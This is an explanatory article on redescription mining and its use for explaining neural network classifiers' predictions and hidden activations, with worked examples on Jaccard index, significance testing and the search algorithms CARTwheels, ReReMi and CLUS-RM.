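# Redescription mining for explaining a classifier's predictions and hidden activations

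## What redescription mining looks for, and how a trained model becomes a data table

Redescription mining searches a table for pairs of differently worded conditions that hold for nearly the same rows. Researchers have used it in ecology, medicine and political science to relate two kinds of facts about the same places, patients or candidates. Since 2022, a few studies have also applied it to neural networks. In these studies, one condition concerns the network's input data, and the other concerns the labels the network predicts or the numbers its internal units compute. A matching pair describes part of the network's behaviour in terms a person can read.

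Galbrun and Miettinen (2018), in *Redescription Mining*, give the example of an ecologist who knows which mammals live in each region of the earth and what the climate is like there. In such data, the areas where either the Eurasian lynx or the Canada lynx lives are roughly those where the maximum March temperature is between −24.4 and 3.4 °C. This describes roughly the same areas in two ways, by their animals and by their weather. On the authors' map, purple marks regions where both descriptions hold, red marks regions that have a lynx but fall outside the temperature range, and blue marks regions inside the range that have no lynx. The smaller the red and blue areas are relative to the purple, the better the match.

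Each region in this example is a case (the papers say "entity"), or one row of the data table. Each column is an attribute, such as the presence of the Canada lynx or the average temperature in May. The analyst separates the attributes into groups called views, here one for mammals and one for climate. A real table of this kind, from Galbrun and Miettinen's *From Black and White to Full Colour* (2012), has 2,575 rows, each a square of Europe about 50 kilometres wide. Its mammal view has 194 yes/no columns. Its climate view has 48 numeric columns, which give the minimum, average and maximum temperature and the average precipitation for each month.

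A query is a condition on the attributes of one view that is true or false for each case. Its smallest parts each test one column, either by using a yes/no value directly, checking for a particular category, or checking whether a number falls within a range. Longer queries combine these tests using "and", "or" and "not". The lynx query needs "or" because the two species live on different continents, so a query with "and" would be true nowhere.

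The support of a query q is the set of cases for which q is true. If E is the set of all cases, then

supp(q) = {e ∈ E : q(e) = true}.

A redescription is a pair of queries, p and q, that come from different views and have nearly the same support. The redescription's support is the overlap, supp(p) ∩ supp(q), shown in purple on the map. The analyst decides how similar the two supports must be. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of cases in both supports divided by the number in at least one of them. A table with more than two views allows longer redescriptions, with one query per view and nearly the same support for every query.

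Without the rule about different views, the search would return trivial results. Galbrun and Miettinen give the example of pairing a query for the regions where polar bears live with a query for the regions where polar bears live and kangaroos do not. The two queries match perfectly, but the result is useless. Some tables have no natural division into views, such as a table of football matches with columns for goals, corners, yellow cards and the referee. Each column can then count as its own view, which at least stops an attribute from appearing in both queries.

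Before redescription mining, ecologists could model a species' climate range, but an expert first had to pick the species. Redescription mining searches for the combination of animals and the combination of temperatures together. The analyst supplies only the table and some limits, such as how long the queries can be or how many cases they must cover. Not having to pick a target first is a large part of the method's appeal for neural networks, where nobody knows in advance which of several hundred neurons is worth examining.

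### Same cases, different conditions

Two queries are co-extensive if they are true of exactly the same cases in the data at hand. They need not mean the same thing, and neither has to imply the other. *Turning CARTwheels* (Ramakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues, 2004), the paper that formulated the task, illustrates this with countries. In its data, five countries have a defence budget above $30 billion (France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and eight have a declared nuclear arsenal. Only France, the United Kingdom and the United States have both. The same three are also the only permanent members of the UN Security Council without a history of communism, since the other two, China and Russia, both have one.

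So "large defence budget and declared nuclear arsenal" covers the same countries as "permanent member and no history of communism". The two queries share no attributes and differ in logical form, since the first combines two properties and the second combines one property with the absence of another. Their agreement depends on the facts recorded in the table. If Japan declared a nuclear arsenal, the first query would cover four countries and the second would still cover three.

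Galbrun (2013), in *Methods for Redescription Mining*, classes the task as descriptive because it aims to describe the data at hand as well as possible rather than to predict unseen cases. She also wants both sides of a redescription to be readable, so she prefers queries that put an explicit range on each attribute and rejects weighted sums of attributes, which she considers too hard to interpret.

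One set of cases can also have many descriptions within a single view. Galbrun and Miettinen list five redescriptions of the polar bear's range in Europe, each with a different temperature:

| Climate query | Range in °C |
|---|---|
| Average temperature in March | −16.7 to −11.5 |
| Maximum temperature in April | −9.6 to −5.6 |
| Average temperature in May | −7.1 to −3.4 |
| Maximum temperature in September | 1.0 to 3.5 |
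| Maximum temperature in October | −4.5 to −1.0 |

Joining these queries with "and" or "or" gives equally good results. All five show only that polar bears live where it is cold. The table doesn't support the claim that March rather than September determines where they live, and an ecologist who saw only one of the five lines could easily be misled. The same problem arises when one side of the match describes a model, and it directly affects whether a match can explain a prediction.

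### Adding a model to the table

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of several classes. In a neural network classifier, the attributes of a case pass through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, which depends on the outputs of earlier layers. The final layer outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is normally the predicted label. A trained network's activations and scores are fixed for a given case, so they can go into the table as further columns, just as a blood test result can.

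In *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025) turn trained networks into data tables with a framework called ExItNeRdoM. They run each case through the trained network and record the activation of every neuron in the layers of interest. Each neuron becomes an attribute, or column, and each layer becomes a view. The original data forms another view, and the predicted labels can form one too. All views share the same rows, one for each case. In one experiment, the rows are 275 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the columns hold the activations of 48 neurons, 24 from each of two networks.

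This procedure analyzes the network after training and does not change it, which makes the result a post hoc explanation.

A small table with invented values shows the arrangement. Suppose a network classifies people as "normal" or "impaired" using a clinician's dementia score (higher is worse) and a word-recall score (higher is better).

| Case | Input: dementia score | Input: word recall | Hidden layer: neuron 9 | Hidden layer: neuron 23 | Output: score for "impaired" | Output: predicted label |
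|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.0 | 52 | 1.62 | 0.00 | 0.04 | normal |
| Patient 2 | 0.5 | 47 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.22 | normal |
| Patient 3 | 1.5 | 38 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.71 | impaired |
| Patient 4 | 2.5 | 31 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.88 | impaired |
| Patient 5 | 5.0 | 22 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 0.97 | impaired |
| Patient 6 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 | impaired |

In this table, the queries "word recall below 40" and "predicted label is impaired" are true of the same patients: 3, 4, 5 and 6. The query "dementia score between 1 and 10" is true only of patients 3, 4 and 5, so it matches the predicted label approximately, missing patient 6. The hidden-layer query "neuron 9 at most 0.485" is also true of patients 3 to 6.

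Comparing inputs with predictions, as in the word-recall example, describes when the model outputs a certain label. This requires no access to the model's interior. The prediction column has to hold the model's own answers, not the doctors' diagnoses, or the redescription would describe the disease instead of the model. The diagnoses are still useful as an extra column, because they show which cases the model got wrong, and the analyst can then look for redescriptions that cover those cases.

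Pairing inputs with activations shows which input values accompany a certain level of activity inside the network. The threshold of 0.485 in the invented table comes from a real result. Mihelčić and colleagues trained a small network on the Alzheimer's data and examined its penultimate layer, the last one before the output. They found that neuron 9 had an activation between 0 and 0.485 for nearly the same patients whose clinical dementia score was between 1 and 10, a range that occurs in people with suspected cognitive impairment. Both conditions held for 125 patients, and the reported Jaccard index of 0.828 implies that at least one held for about 151. A query can select low activity as well as high. Here the activation range starts at zero, so it includes patients for whom the neuron had zero activation.

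Redescription mining can also leave out the input data and compare one network's activations with another's. The networks may differ in architecture and size, as long as the same cases have gone through all of them. Mihelčić and colleagues did this with three image classifiers they had trained on handwritten digits. One of their redescriptions combines ranges for two neurons in one network, a negated range for one neuron in another, and ranges for two neurons in the third. All three queries hold for 784 images, with a Jaccard index of 0.612. The preprint reports around 304 exceptions, but that figure is inconsistent with the index, which implies that nearly 500 images satisfy at least one query but not all three. Established measures of similarity between layers, such as SVCCA and CKA, return a number. A redescription is more specific because it shows which neurons and ranges go together.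 The same procedure works for two layers of a single network.

The analyst has to choose which layers to record. Mihelčić and colleagues recommend the penultimate layer for understanding final predictions, and intermediate layers for studying how the architecture or the random starting weights affected what the network learned.

The choice of input columns deserves at least as much thought. For the patients, the raw inputs are already meaningful, but a reader would learn very little from a query about the brightness of individual pixels. Méger, Courteille and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Spatiotemporal Land Cover Classifier with Attention and Redescription Mining*, faced this problem with a network that classifies land from a year of satellite images. Each case is a pixel, and each yes/no column in the readable view records whether the pixel shows a particular pattern over time,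 such as a value that is medium at some date, high at a later date and then medium again. They looked for redescriptions that pair such a pattern with ranges of activation for one or more neurons.

The network receives the image values, not these pattern columns. The researchers compute the patterns separately to describe what the network might have picked up. "Input view" is thus a slightly loose term, since it covers any readable data about the cases, including data that the model never used. This lets an analyst bring in whatever knowledge is available, but a redescription can only use the columns provided. If a neuron responds to something that no column or combination of columns expresses, the search will find either no good match or a substitute that happens to occur in the same cases.

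### Origins

Kumar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2003) posted a preprint of *Turning CARTwheels* in November 2003, and the conference paper followed in August 2004. Ramakrishnan and colleagues called a redescription a "shift-of-vocabulary" and were thinking mainly of biology, where researchers can group the same genes by function, location in the cell or response to heat. Their method accepted only yes/no attributes, so users had to divide numerical data into bins first. Galbrun and Miettinen removed that restriction in 2012 with ReReMi, an algorithm that handles categories and numbers and picks the ranges during the search. This is useful for neural networks, because activations are numbers and there is rarely a reason to prefer a particular cut-off in advance. Méger and colleagues applied ReReMi to their land-cover network in 2022, and a journal article, *Explaining the decisions and the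 functioning of a convolutional spatiotemporal land cover classifier* (2024), continued that work. When Mihelčić and colleagues released their general framework in January 2025, the land-cover studies were the only earlier attempts they knew of to explain a neural network with redescriptions.

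## How a match between two queries is measured

Exact matches are rare in real data, so analysts rely on the Jaccard index to judge how close a match is. Any two queries p and q sort the cases into four groups, which Galbrun and Miettinen label as follows:

- E₁₁: both queries are true
- E₁₀: only p is true
- E₀₁: only q is true
- E₀₀: neither is true

On the lynx map, the first three groups were the purple, red and blue areas. In terms of these groups, with vertical bars for the number of cases in a set, the index is

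J(p, q) = |E₁₁| / (|E₁₁| + |E₁₀| + |E₀₁|).

It runs from 0, when no case satisfies both queries, to 1, when the queries are co-extensive.

Suppose a bank's model rejects 200 of 1,000 loan applicants. Let p be a query on income and debt that is true of 180 applicants, and let q be "predicted label is reject". Both are true of 150 applicants.

| | Model rejects | Model accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
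| Income-and-debt query true | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Income-and-debt query false | 50 | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

At least one query is true of 150 + 30 + 50 = 230 applicants, so J = 150/230 = 0.65.

The Jaccard index leaves out the 770 applicants in the "neither" group. If they counted as agreement, the two queries would agree on 920 of the 1,000 cases, for a score of 0.92 instead of 0.65. Two queries that are each true of ten applicants, with none in common, would agree on 980 cases because both are false almost everywhere, even though their Jaccard index is 0. Agreement over all cases is a common way to score fidelity, meaning how well a readable imitation of a model reproduces its outputs, so a query's fidelity and its Jaccard index can differ widely.

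### Precision and recall

If we use the income-and-debt query to guess the model's answer, we can make two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of applicants satisfying the query whom the model rejects, here 150/180 = 0.83. Recall is the share of rejected applicants whom the query covers, here 150/200 = 0.75. The Jaccard index combines the two. From the definitions,

1/precision = (|E₁₁| + |E₁₀|) / |E₁₁| = 1 + |E₁₀|/|E₁₁|

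1/recall = (|E₁₁| + |E₀₁|) / |E₁₁| = 1 + |E₀₁|/|E₁₁|.

Adding these and subtracting 1 gives 1 + (|E₁₀| + |E₀₁|)/|E₁₁|, which is 1/J. Therefore

J = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1).

For the loan model this is 1/(1.20 + 1.33 − 1) = 0.65, as before.

J can never exceed the lower of precision and recall, so a J of 0.65 means that both are at least 0.65, but it doesn't show which is lower. A stricter query that is true of only 130 applicants, all of them rejected, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.65 and a J of 0.65. A looser query that is true of 308 applicants, including all 200 whom the model rejects, also has a J of 0.65, but its precision is 0.65 and its recall is 1. In this data, every applicant who satisfied the strict query was rejected, and every applicant who failed the loose one was accepted. An applicant would want to know which of these situations applies, so the four counts are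 worth reporting alongside J.

### Why the Jaccard index rather than another measure

Galbrun and Miettinen treat a redescription as a pair of rules, "if p then q" and "if q then p". A rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its "if" part that also meet its "then" part. In the loan example, the two confidences are the precision and the recall. Both must be high in a good redescription, and setting a minimum J ensures that neither falls below that value.

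An alternative is to average the two confidences. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score, their geometric mean is the cosine similarity, and the arithmetic mean is a third option. For the loan pair, all three are about 0.79. They differ more when one confidence is much higher than the other. A query that is true of only 20 applicants, all rejected, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.55, which is high for a query that misses nine-tenths of the rejections. The cosine similarity is 0.32, F1 is 0.18 and J is 0.1.

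Since J = F1/(2 − F1), J and F1 always rank pairs of queries in the same order. Galbrun and Miettinen prefer J partly because 1 − J is a proper distance, meaning that going from p to q through a third query r is never shorter than going directly. With 1 − F1, it can be shorter. If p is true only of patient 1, q only of patient 2, and r of both, the F1 distance is 1/3 from p to r and 1/3 from r to q, but 1 from p to q. The corresponding Jaccard distances are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

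This property is useful when a neuron query links an input query to a predicted label. If the input query matches the neuron query with J = 0.9, and the neuron query matches the label with J = 0.9, then the input query must match the label with J of at least 0.8. This lower bound falls quickly as the matches weaken, to only 0.30 when both have J = 0.65.

Galbrun and Miettinen also give a practical reason for keeping J. When they wrote, every redescription mining algorithm already tried to maximize it, so they thought it would take very strong reasons to switch to another measure.

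The four counts require each query to be either true or false for every case, but patient records have gaps. In one of the datasets used by Mihelčić, Šimić and colleagues (2017), in *Using redescription mining to relate clinical and biological characteristics*, many blood measurements are missing for 31% of the 820 people. Suppose that 20 of the 50 rejected applicants outside the income-and-debt query have no recorded debt, so the query cannot be evaluated for them. Assuming that it is true of all 20 raises J to 170/230 = 0.74. Leaving them out gives 150/210 = 0.71. The 2017 study used a stricter rule and counted a query as false wherever missing values made it impossible to evaluate, which would keep J at 0.65 in this example.

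### High scores by chance

Two unrelated queries can have a high J when each is true of most applicants. If each is true of 800 of the 1,000 applicants, we expect both to be true of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 640. At least one would then be true of 800 + 800 − 640 = 960, giving J = 640/960 = 0.67, which is slightly higher than the score of the informative pair. Two queries of this size cannot score below 0.6, because they must share at least 600 applicants.

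The chance level depends heavily on how many cases the queries cover. For two unrelated queries that each cover a share a of the cases, J is about a/(2 − a):

| Share covered by each query | J expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

Queries with broad support are easy to build. "Not" turns a rare condition into one that holds almost everywhere, and "or" can join unrelated conditions until they cover most of the table. In an extreme example from Galbrun and Miettinen, the football matches where the home team scored at least zero goals are exactly those where the away team did. Similarly, many neural networks use neurons whose output cannot fall below zero, and for such a neuron "activation at least 0" is true of every case.

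One remedy is to cap the support. In their 2025 experiments on neural networks, Mihelčić and colleagues discarded redescriptions whose queries were jointly true of more than 80% of the cases. This cap would still allow the two unrelated queries above, which share 64% of the applicants, and even two unrelated queries that each cover 89%, which have a J of about 0.80. The 2017 Alzheimer's study capped the support at half the cases, but that still allows unrelated queries with a J of about 0.54. A cap therefore also needs a test of whether the overlap is larger than chance would produce.

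### The p-value of one redescription

The usual test, which Galbrun and Miettinen credit to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, compares the observed overlap with the overlap of two random sets. Let n be the number of cases. The chance model puts each case into the first set with probability |supp(p)|/n and, independently, into the second with probability |supp(q)|/n. A case then lands in both with probability

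α = |supp(p)| · |supp(q)| / n².

The size of the overlap follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability α, the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the one observed:

p-value = Σ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = |supp(p) ∩ supp(q)| to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n.

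For the loan pair, α = 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, so the expected overlap is 36 applicants. The observed overlap is 150. For the two broad queries, α = 0.64, so the expected overlap is 640, the same as the overlap we assumed.

| | Loan pair | Two unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by each | 180 and 200 | 800 and 800 |
| Cases covered by both | 150 | 640 |
| J | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 36 | 640 |
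| p-value | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.51 |

At the common threshold of 0.01, the test keeps the loan pair and rejects the broad pair, which J cannot tell apart. In their 2017 study, Mihelčić and colleagues matched a query on memory and mood scores, true of 204 of 820 people, with a query on a blood count and a brain-imaging score, true of 172. Both queries were true of 156 people, compared with about 43 expected by chance. J was 0.709, and the p-value was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, well under that threshold.

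But a low p-value doesn't mean that a match is close. If the income-and-debt query and the rejections shared only 51 applicants instead of 150, the p-value would still be just under 0.01, but J would be 0.16. The studies therefore also set a minimum J, which was 0.2 in the 2017 study and ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 in the 2025 experiments.

Galbrun and Miettinen also describe a version that holds the two supports at their actual sizes and only shuffles which cases belong to them. The overlap then follows a hypergeometric distribution, and an overlap of exactly k has probability

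C(|supp(p)|, k) · C(n − |supp(p)|, |supp(q)| − k) / C(n, |supp(q)|).

(Their book misprints a term in the second factor as |supp(p)| − k.) Summing from the observed overlap upwards gives the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. The choice between the binomial and hypergeometric models matters most for broad queries. In the binomial model the sizes of the random sets also vary, so chance overlaps are more spread out. Two queries that each cover 800 of 1,000 cases need to share about 676 cases to reach a p-value of 0.01 under the binomial model, but only about 653 under the hypergeometric model.

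Both versions test only whether the two supports are unrelated. A classifier computes its labels from its inputs, so we would expect at least one input query to overlap with a label more than chance predicts. Both versions also treat the cases as independent. Neighbouring pixels in a satellite image often show the same field, so a thousand of them may carry much less information than a thousand unrelated applicants, and the p-value will then be too small. Finally, the calculation applies to one pair chosen in advance, but a search that tries thousands of pairs will find some low p-values by chance.

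A different test checks whether a combination of conditions is more common than its parts suggest. If 40% of applicants have a low income and 30% have high debt, and the two are independent, then "low income and high debt" should hold for 12% of them, or 120 applicants. The query in the example holds for 180. Galbrun and Miettinen show how to calculate the expected share for any combination of "and", "or" and "not", and then apply the same binomial sum. The test works for a single query as well as for a pair joined by "and".

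### Minimum support

A pair of queries can pass the binomial test even when its support is very small. Suppose two queries are each true of one applicant out of 1,000, and it is the same applicant. J is 1 and the p-value is 0.001, so the pair passes both thresholds, although it describes a single person. Numeric attributes make such pairs easy to find, because a narrow enough range can isolate almost anyone.

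A minimum support rules them out. Mihelčić and colleagues required at least 10 cases in their neural network experiments. One of their examples, which links three neurons to five clinical measurements, is just above this limit. Both queries are true of 12 patients, and at least one is true of 16, so J is 0.75. The p-value is 7.85 × 10⁻¹³, but it does not measure how much J would change if four patients switched between satisfying both queries and satisfying only one, which would be a great deal.

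The 2017 study searched separately for redescriptions covering 5–10, 11–39, 40–99 and at least 100 people. J tended to be higher in the smallest and largest bands than in the two between. In the smallest band, the queries combined many attributes with very specific ranges and picked out people with similar diagnoses. In the largest, many accurate matches used wide ranges and mixed people with different levels of impairment, though some picked out groups of healthy people. A high J can therefore come from a very narrow or very general description, and the support limits determine which kinds the analyst sees.

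### Adding a third query

For three or more queries, Mihelčić and colleagues define J the same way, as the number of cases for which every query is true divided by the number for which at least one is. Adding a query never raises the first number or lowers the second, so J never goes up.

Suppose a neuron in the loan model is highly active for 190 applicants: 140 of the 150 in the original overlap, 10 who satisfy only the income-and-debt query, 20 whom the model rejects but who do not satisfy that query, and 20 from the "neither" group. All three queries are true of 140 applicants and at least one is true of 250, so J falls from 0.65 for the original two queries to 0.56 for all three. Yet the neuron query matches each of the other two slightly better than they match each other, with J = 0.68 for the income-and-debt query and 0.70 for the rejections.

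The J expected by chance also falls. For unrelated queries that each cover 80% of the cases, it is about 0.67 with two queries and 0.52 with three. The binomial test can still be used, with α as the product of all three shares. A fixed minimum J is harder to apply across different numbers of queries, because it is stricter for four queries than for two. Mihelčić and colleagues used 0.3 for comparisons of two, three and four views.

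Galbrun and Miettinen note that one could instead use the worst or the average of the pairwise distances, and they consider none of these options inherently better. In the loan example, the worst pair has a J of 0.65 and the average is 0.68. However, pairwise scores can be above zero even when nothing satisfies all the queries. If three queries are true of patients 1 and 2, patients 2 and 3, and patients 1 and 3 respectively, each pair has a J of 1/3, but the three-way index is 0 because no patient satisfies all three.

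## How the search finds matching queries

A search over eight loan applicants, with invented values, is small enough to follow by hand. Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the two neurons belong to a network that decides on loans.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 24 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
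| 4 | 20 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 44 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 76 | 27 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 52 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each column has eight different values. A range can start at any of them and end at the same value or a higher one, which gives 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 ranges per column. Joining an income range to a debt range with "and" gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 input queries. There are also 1,296 neuron queries, which makes about 1.7 million pairs, and a computer can test them all in moments.

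Testing every pair of queries becomes impractical for a fairly small table. With 200 applicants, ten inputs and 50 neurons, each column has up to 20,100 ranges. Even if every query joins exactly two columns with "and", there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ input queries and 4.9 × 10¹¹ neuron queries, which make 9 × 10²¹ pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 285,000 years.

Allowing "or" and "not" further increases the number of possible queries. Galbrun and Miettinen point out that k yes/no conditions yield 2^(2^k) different queries. The conditions can be true or false in 2^k combinations, and a query can either match or not match each combination. Five conditions give about 4.3 billion queries, and two views with five yes/no columns each give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Most of these queries would be unreadable, so analysts limit their length and form, but usually too many remain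 to search exhaustively.

The Jaccard index J is little help in narrowing the search. In the table, "debt at least 16" and "neuron 1 at least 0.7" have a J of 4/5 = 0.8. Adding "and income at most 44" to the first query raises J to 1, but adding "and income at most 26" instead lowers it to 0.75. Because J can rise or fall when a query is extended, a low J doesn't justify discarding all of the query's possible extensions.

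### Mining each view separately

One approach collects promising queries in each view separately, then compares their supports. It works on yes/no columns, so the analyst must first divide incomes and activations into bins. The algorithm starts with the single conditions that hold for enough cases, joins them with "and" into pairs, then triples, and so on.

The algorithm can use support, but not J, to rule out longer combinations without checking them. Adding a condition with "and" can never increase the number of cases that match. If only 8 of 1,000 applicants are students with high debt, and the minimum support is 10, the algorithm can skip every longer combination that includes those two conditions. Mining stops when no further combination reaches the minimum. The algorithm then compares the queries from one view with those from the other and keeps the pairs whose J is high enough.

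Gallo, Miettinen and Mannila's MID algorithm (2008) extends this scheme to "or" and "not". It takes the combinations found in one view, adds their negations, and joins them with "and" and "or" for a user-set number of rounds. After each round it keeps only the N queries with the lowest p-values, and at the end it pairs queries across the two views. Because MID selects queries within each view without using the other view, it can drop an input query that would have matched a neuron perfectly.

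A related procedure, based on an algorithm called CHARM-L, looks for exact matches in a single table where every column is its own view. Suppose the students without savings are exactly the students who rent. The longest combination describing this group is "student, no savings, renting", and two shorter ones, "student and no savings" and "student and renting", pick out the same people. The procedure finds such pairs of shortest combinations and separates out the part they share, here "student". The result is a conditional redescription, in which "no savings" and "renting" describe the same people among students.

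This kind of exhaustive search needs no starting point and finds every match that its restricted query language can express. But the bins are a serious limitation for neurons. If a neuron's useful threshold is 0.5 and the bins end at 0.4 and 0.8, the search cannot find that threshold.

### Alternating decision trees

Once one query is fixed, finding its partner is an ordinary classification problem. The cases in the query's support are the positive examples, the rest are negative, and the task is to tell them apart using the columns of the other view. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their CARTwheels algorithm on this idea.

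CARTwheels solves the problem with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests. The algorithm starts with all cases in one group, applies the test that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each resulting group. A branch ends in a leaf when its cases all have the same label, when no test improves the separation, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth. The tests along one branch form an "and" query, and joining several branches with "or" gives a longer query.

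The usual measure of separation is entropy, H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the share of cases with label x. In this example, the positive cases are the applicants whose neuron 1 is above 0.5 (1, 2, 3 and 6). They make up half the table, so the entropy is 1. A test at a debt of 13 puts applicants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 on one side and 4, 5 and 8 on the other. The entropy is 0.72 in the first group and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.45 weighted by group size, so the test reduces entropy by 0.55. If the remaining entropy falls to zero, every leaf contains a single label, and the query built from the positive leaves matches the target exactly.

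CARTwheels takes two yes/no tables. To get its first labels, it goes through the columns of one view in an arbitrary order and labels each case with the first column that is true for it. It then runs the following loop:

1. Build a tree on the other view that predicts the current labels.
2. Give every case the majority label of its leaf.
3. Use these new labels as the target for a tree on the first view, and continue switching sides.

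The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds. For each label, CARTwheels reads one query from each of two consecutive trees and keeps the pair if the supports are similar enough.

A tree that predicts its target almost perfectly may produce an accurate redescription, but it also stops the search, because the next target is nearly the same as the last. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore argued for allowing some impurity in the trees. Occasionally choosing the second- or third-best test lets the search reach parts of the table it would otherwise miss.

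Zinchenko, Galbrun and Miettinen introduced two variants in 2015, SplitT and LayeredT, which also accept numeric columns. Both start from a single column and repeat the process for every column in either view. SplitT builds a one-test tree on the opposite view, then another on the original view. It then starts over with trees two tests deep, and so on up to the maximum depth. LayeredT keeps the trees it has and adds one more test to each branch, so it cannot revise an early test that later turns out badly.

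Each starting column leads to at most one redescription in these two algorithms, so the results depend heavily on the choice of starting columns. Neither algorithm accepts missing values. The queries can also be hard to read, because different branches of a tree share tests. Galbrun and Miettinen give the form "(a and b and not c) or (not a and d and e)", where a is required in one half and excluded in the other.

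### Growing queries one condition at a time

ReReMi, the algorithm that Méger and colleagues later applied to their land-cover network, builds both queries at once. It first scores pairs of single conditions, one from each view, and keeps the best as starting points. It then tries every way of adding one condition to either side with "and" or "or", with or without "not". It keeps the few best results, typically four, and extends each in the next round. It stops extending a pair of queries when no addition improves the match, no unused attribute remains, or both queries have reached their maximum length.

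ReReMi keeps several candidates because the best first addition may not lead to a good redescription. It also records the redescriptions it has already generated and excludes additions that would produce them again.

To keep queries readable, the search allows each attribute to appear only once and requires that a query can be evaluated from left to right. For example, "(a or b) and not c" is allowed, but "(a and b) or (c and d)" is not, because it requires computing two separate results before joining them.

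The scoring is efficient because an addition changes only some of the four counts. Write E₁₁(v) for the cases in E₁₁ where the new condition v is true, and likewise for the other groups. Then

J(p and v, q) = |E₁₁(v)| / (|E₁₀(v)| + |E₀₁| + |E₁₁|)

J(p or v, q) = (|E₁₁| + |E₀₁(v)|) / (|E₁₀| + |E₀₁| + |E₁₁| + |E₀₀(v)|).

For numeric attributes, ReReMi also has to choose the range. Suppose p is "debt at least 16" and q is "neuron 1 at least 0.7". Both are true of applicants 1, 2, 3 and 6, and only p is true of applicant 7. Adding a condition to p with "and" can affect only these five applicants, whose incomes are 18, 22, 26, 44 and 76. ReReMi needs to consider an upper limit only where, in order of income, an applicant who satisfies both queries is followed by one who satisfies only p. This happens once, after 44. No applicant with an income below 18 needs excluding, so only one of the 15 possible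 ranges is left to test. Adding "income at most 44" to p gives J = 4 / (0 + 0 + 4) = 1.

Galbrun and Miettinen call these useful limits cut points. For a table like the one in the lynx example, with about 55,000 regions, 48 climate columns and 4,700 species, they estimate that the search would take at most around 10¹⁵ operations if every value could be a limit. In practice it takes far fewer, because the number of operations depends on the number of cut points, which is usually much smaller than the number of cases.

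The shortcut works less well at the start of the search if both views are numeric, because ReReMi then has to choose two ranges together and may have to group the values into buckets first. This is a problem when pairing blood tests with activations. The land-cover studies largely avoid it because their pattern columns contain only yes or no.

Galbrun considers this kind of growth well suited to numeric data, since an alternating search would repeatedly rebuild the same ranges. But she also reports side effects of adjustable ranges. In a table of 6,455 computer scientists with a minimum support of 10, many of the redescriptions with numeric ranges covered exactly 10 people, which did not happen with yes/no columns. Conditions added later to a query also tend to correct only a few cases each, so the analyst may want to require a minimum contribution from each condition. ReReMi recovered redescriptions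 that Galbrun and Miettinen had planted in artificial data, but it is not guaranteed to find the best match.

### Many targets in one tree

SplitT and LayeredT build a tree for one target at a time. CLUS-RM, which Mihelčić and colleagues later adapted for neurons, builds a tree for hundreds of targets at once. Mihelčić, Džeroski and colleagues describe the algorithm in *A framework for redescription set construction* (2016) and credit these multi-target trees for the many accurate redescriptions it produces.

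CLUS-RM uses predictive clustering trees, which are decision trees that can predict many target columns together. Each test reduces the variance of all the targets, rather than the entropy of one label, so the cases within a group become more alike across the targets. Every node below the root, not just each leaf, defines a group of cases and an "and" query that describes it.

To start without a target, CLUS-RM copies each view and shuffles the values within each column. A copied applicant might have the income of applicant 7 and the debt of applicant 5. This keeps each column's values but breaks the relationships between columns. CLUS-RM then labels the real cases 1 and the shuffled ones 0, and builds a tree to tell them apart. The tree's nodes tend to pick out combinations of values that occur together in the real data.

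Each query from this tree then becomes a target column for the other view, with 1 for the cases it covers and 0 for the rest. CLUS-RM trains a new tree on that view to predict all these columns, and the tree's nodes supply the next set of queries and targets. In every round, CLUS-RM compares the new queries with those from the opposite view and keeps the pairs that meet the limits on J, p-value and support. It runs two such sequences in parallel, one starting from each view.

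### One alternation by hand

Suppose the initial input tree for the eight applicants first tests whether income is at most 36, and then tests the lower-income group for debt above 12. To keep the arithmetic short, let every tree split only groups of five or more. The initial tree then has four nodes below the root, which give the following targets:

| Query | Target is 1 for applicants |
|---|---|
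| Income at most 36 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Income above 36 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Income at most 36 and debt above 12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Income at most 36 and debt at most 12 | 4, 5 |

The next tree uses the two neurons to predict all four target columns. If a of the m applicants in a group have the value 1 on a target, the variance multiplied by m is a(m − a)/m. For the whole table, the sum over the four targets is 15/8 + 15/8 + 15/8 + 12/8 = 7.125. Splitting neuron 1 at 0.5 separates applicants 1, 2, 3 and 6 from applicants 4, 5, 7 and 8. The sums for these groups are 2.25 and 3, which total 5.25. Each of the other 13 possible splits on the two neurons gives a total of at least 5.6, so the tree uses this one. Both groups have four applicants, and the tree stops.

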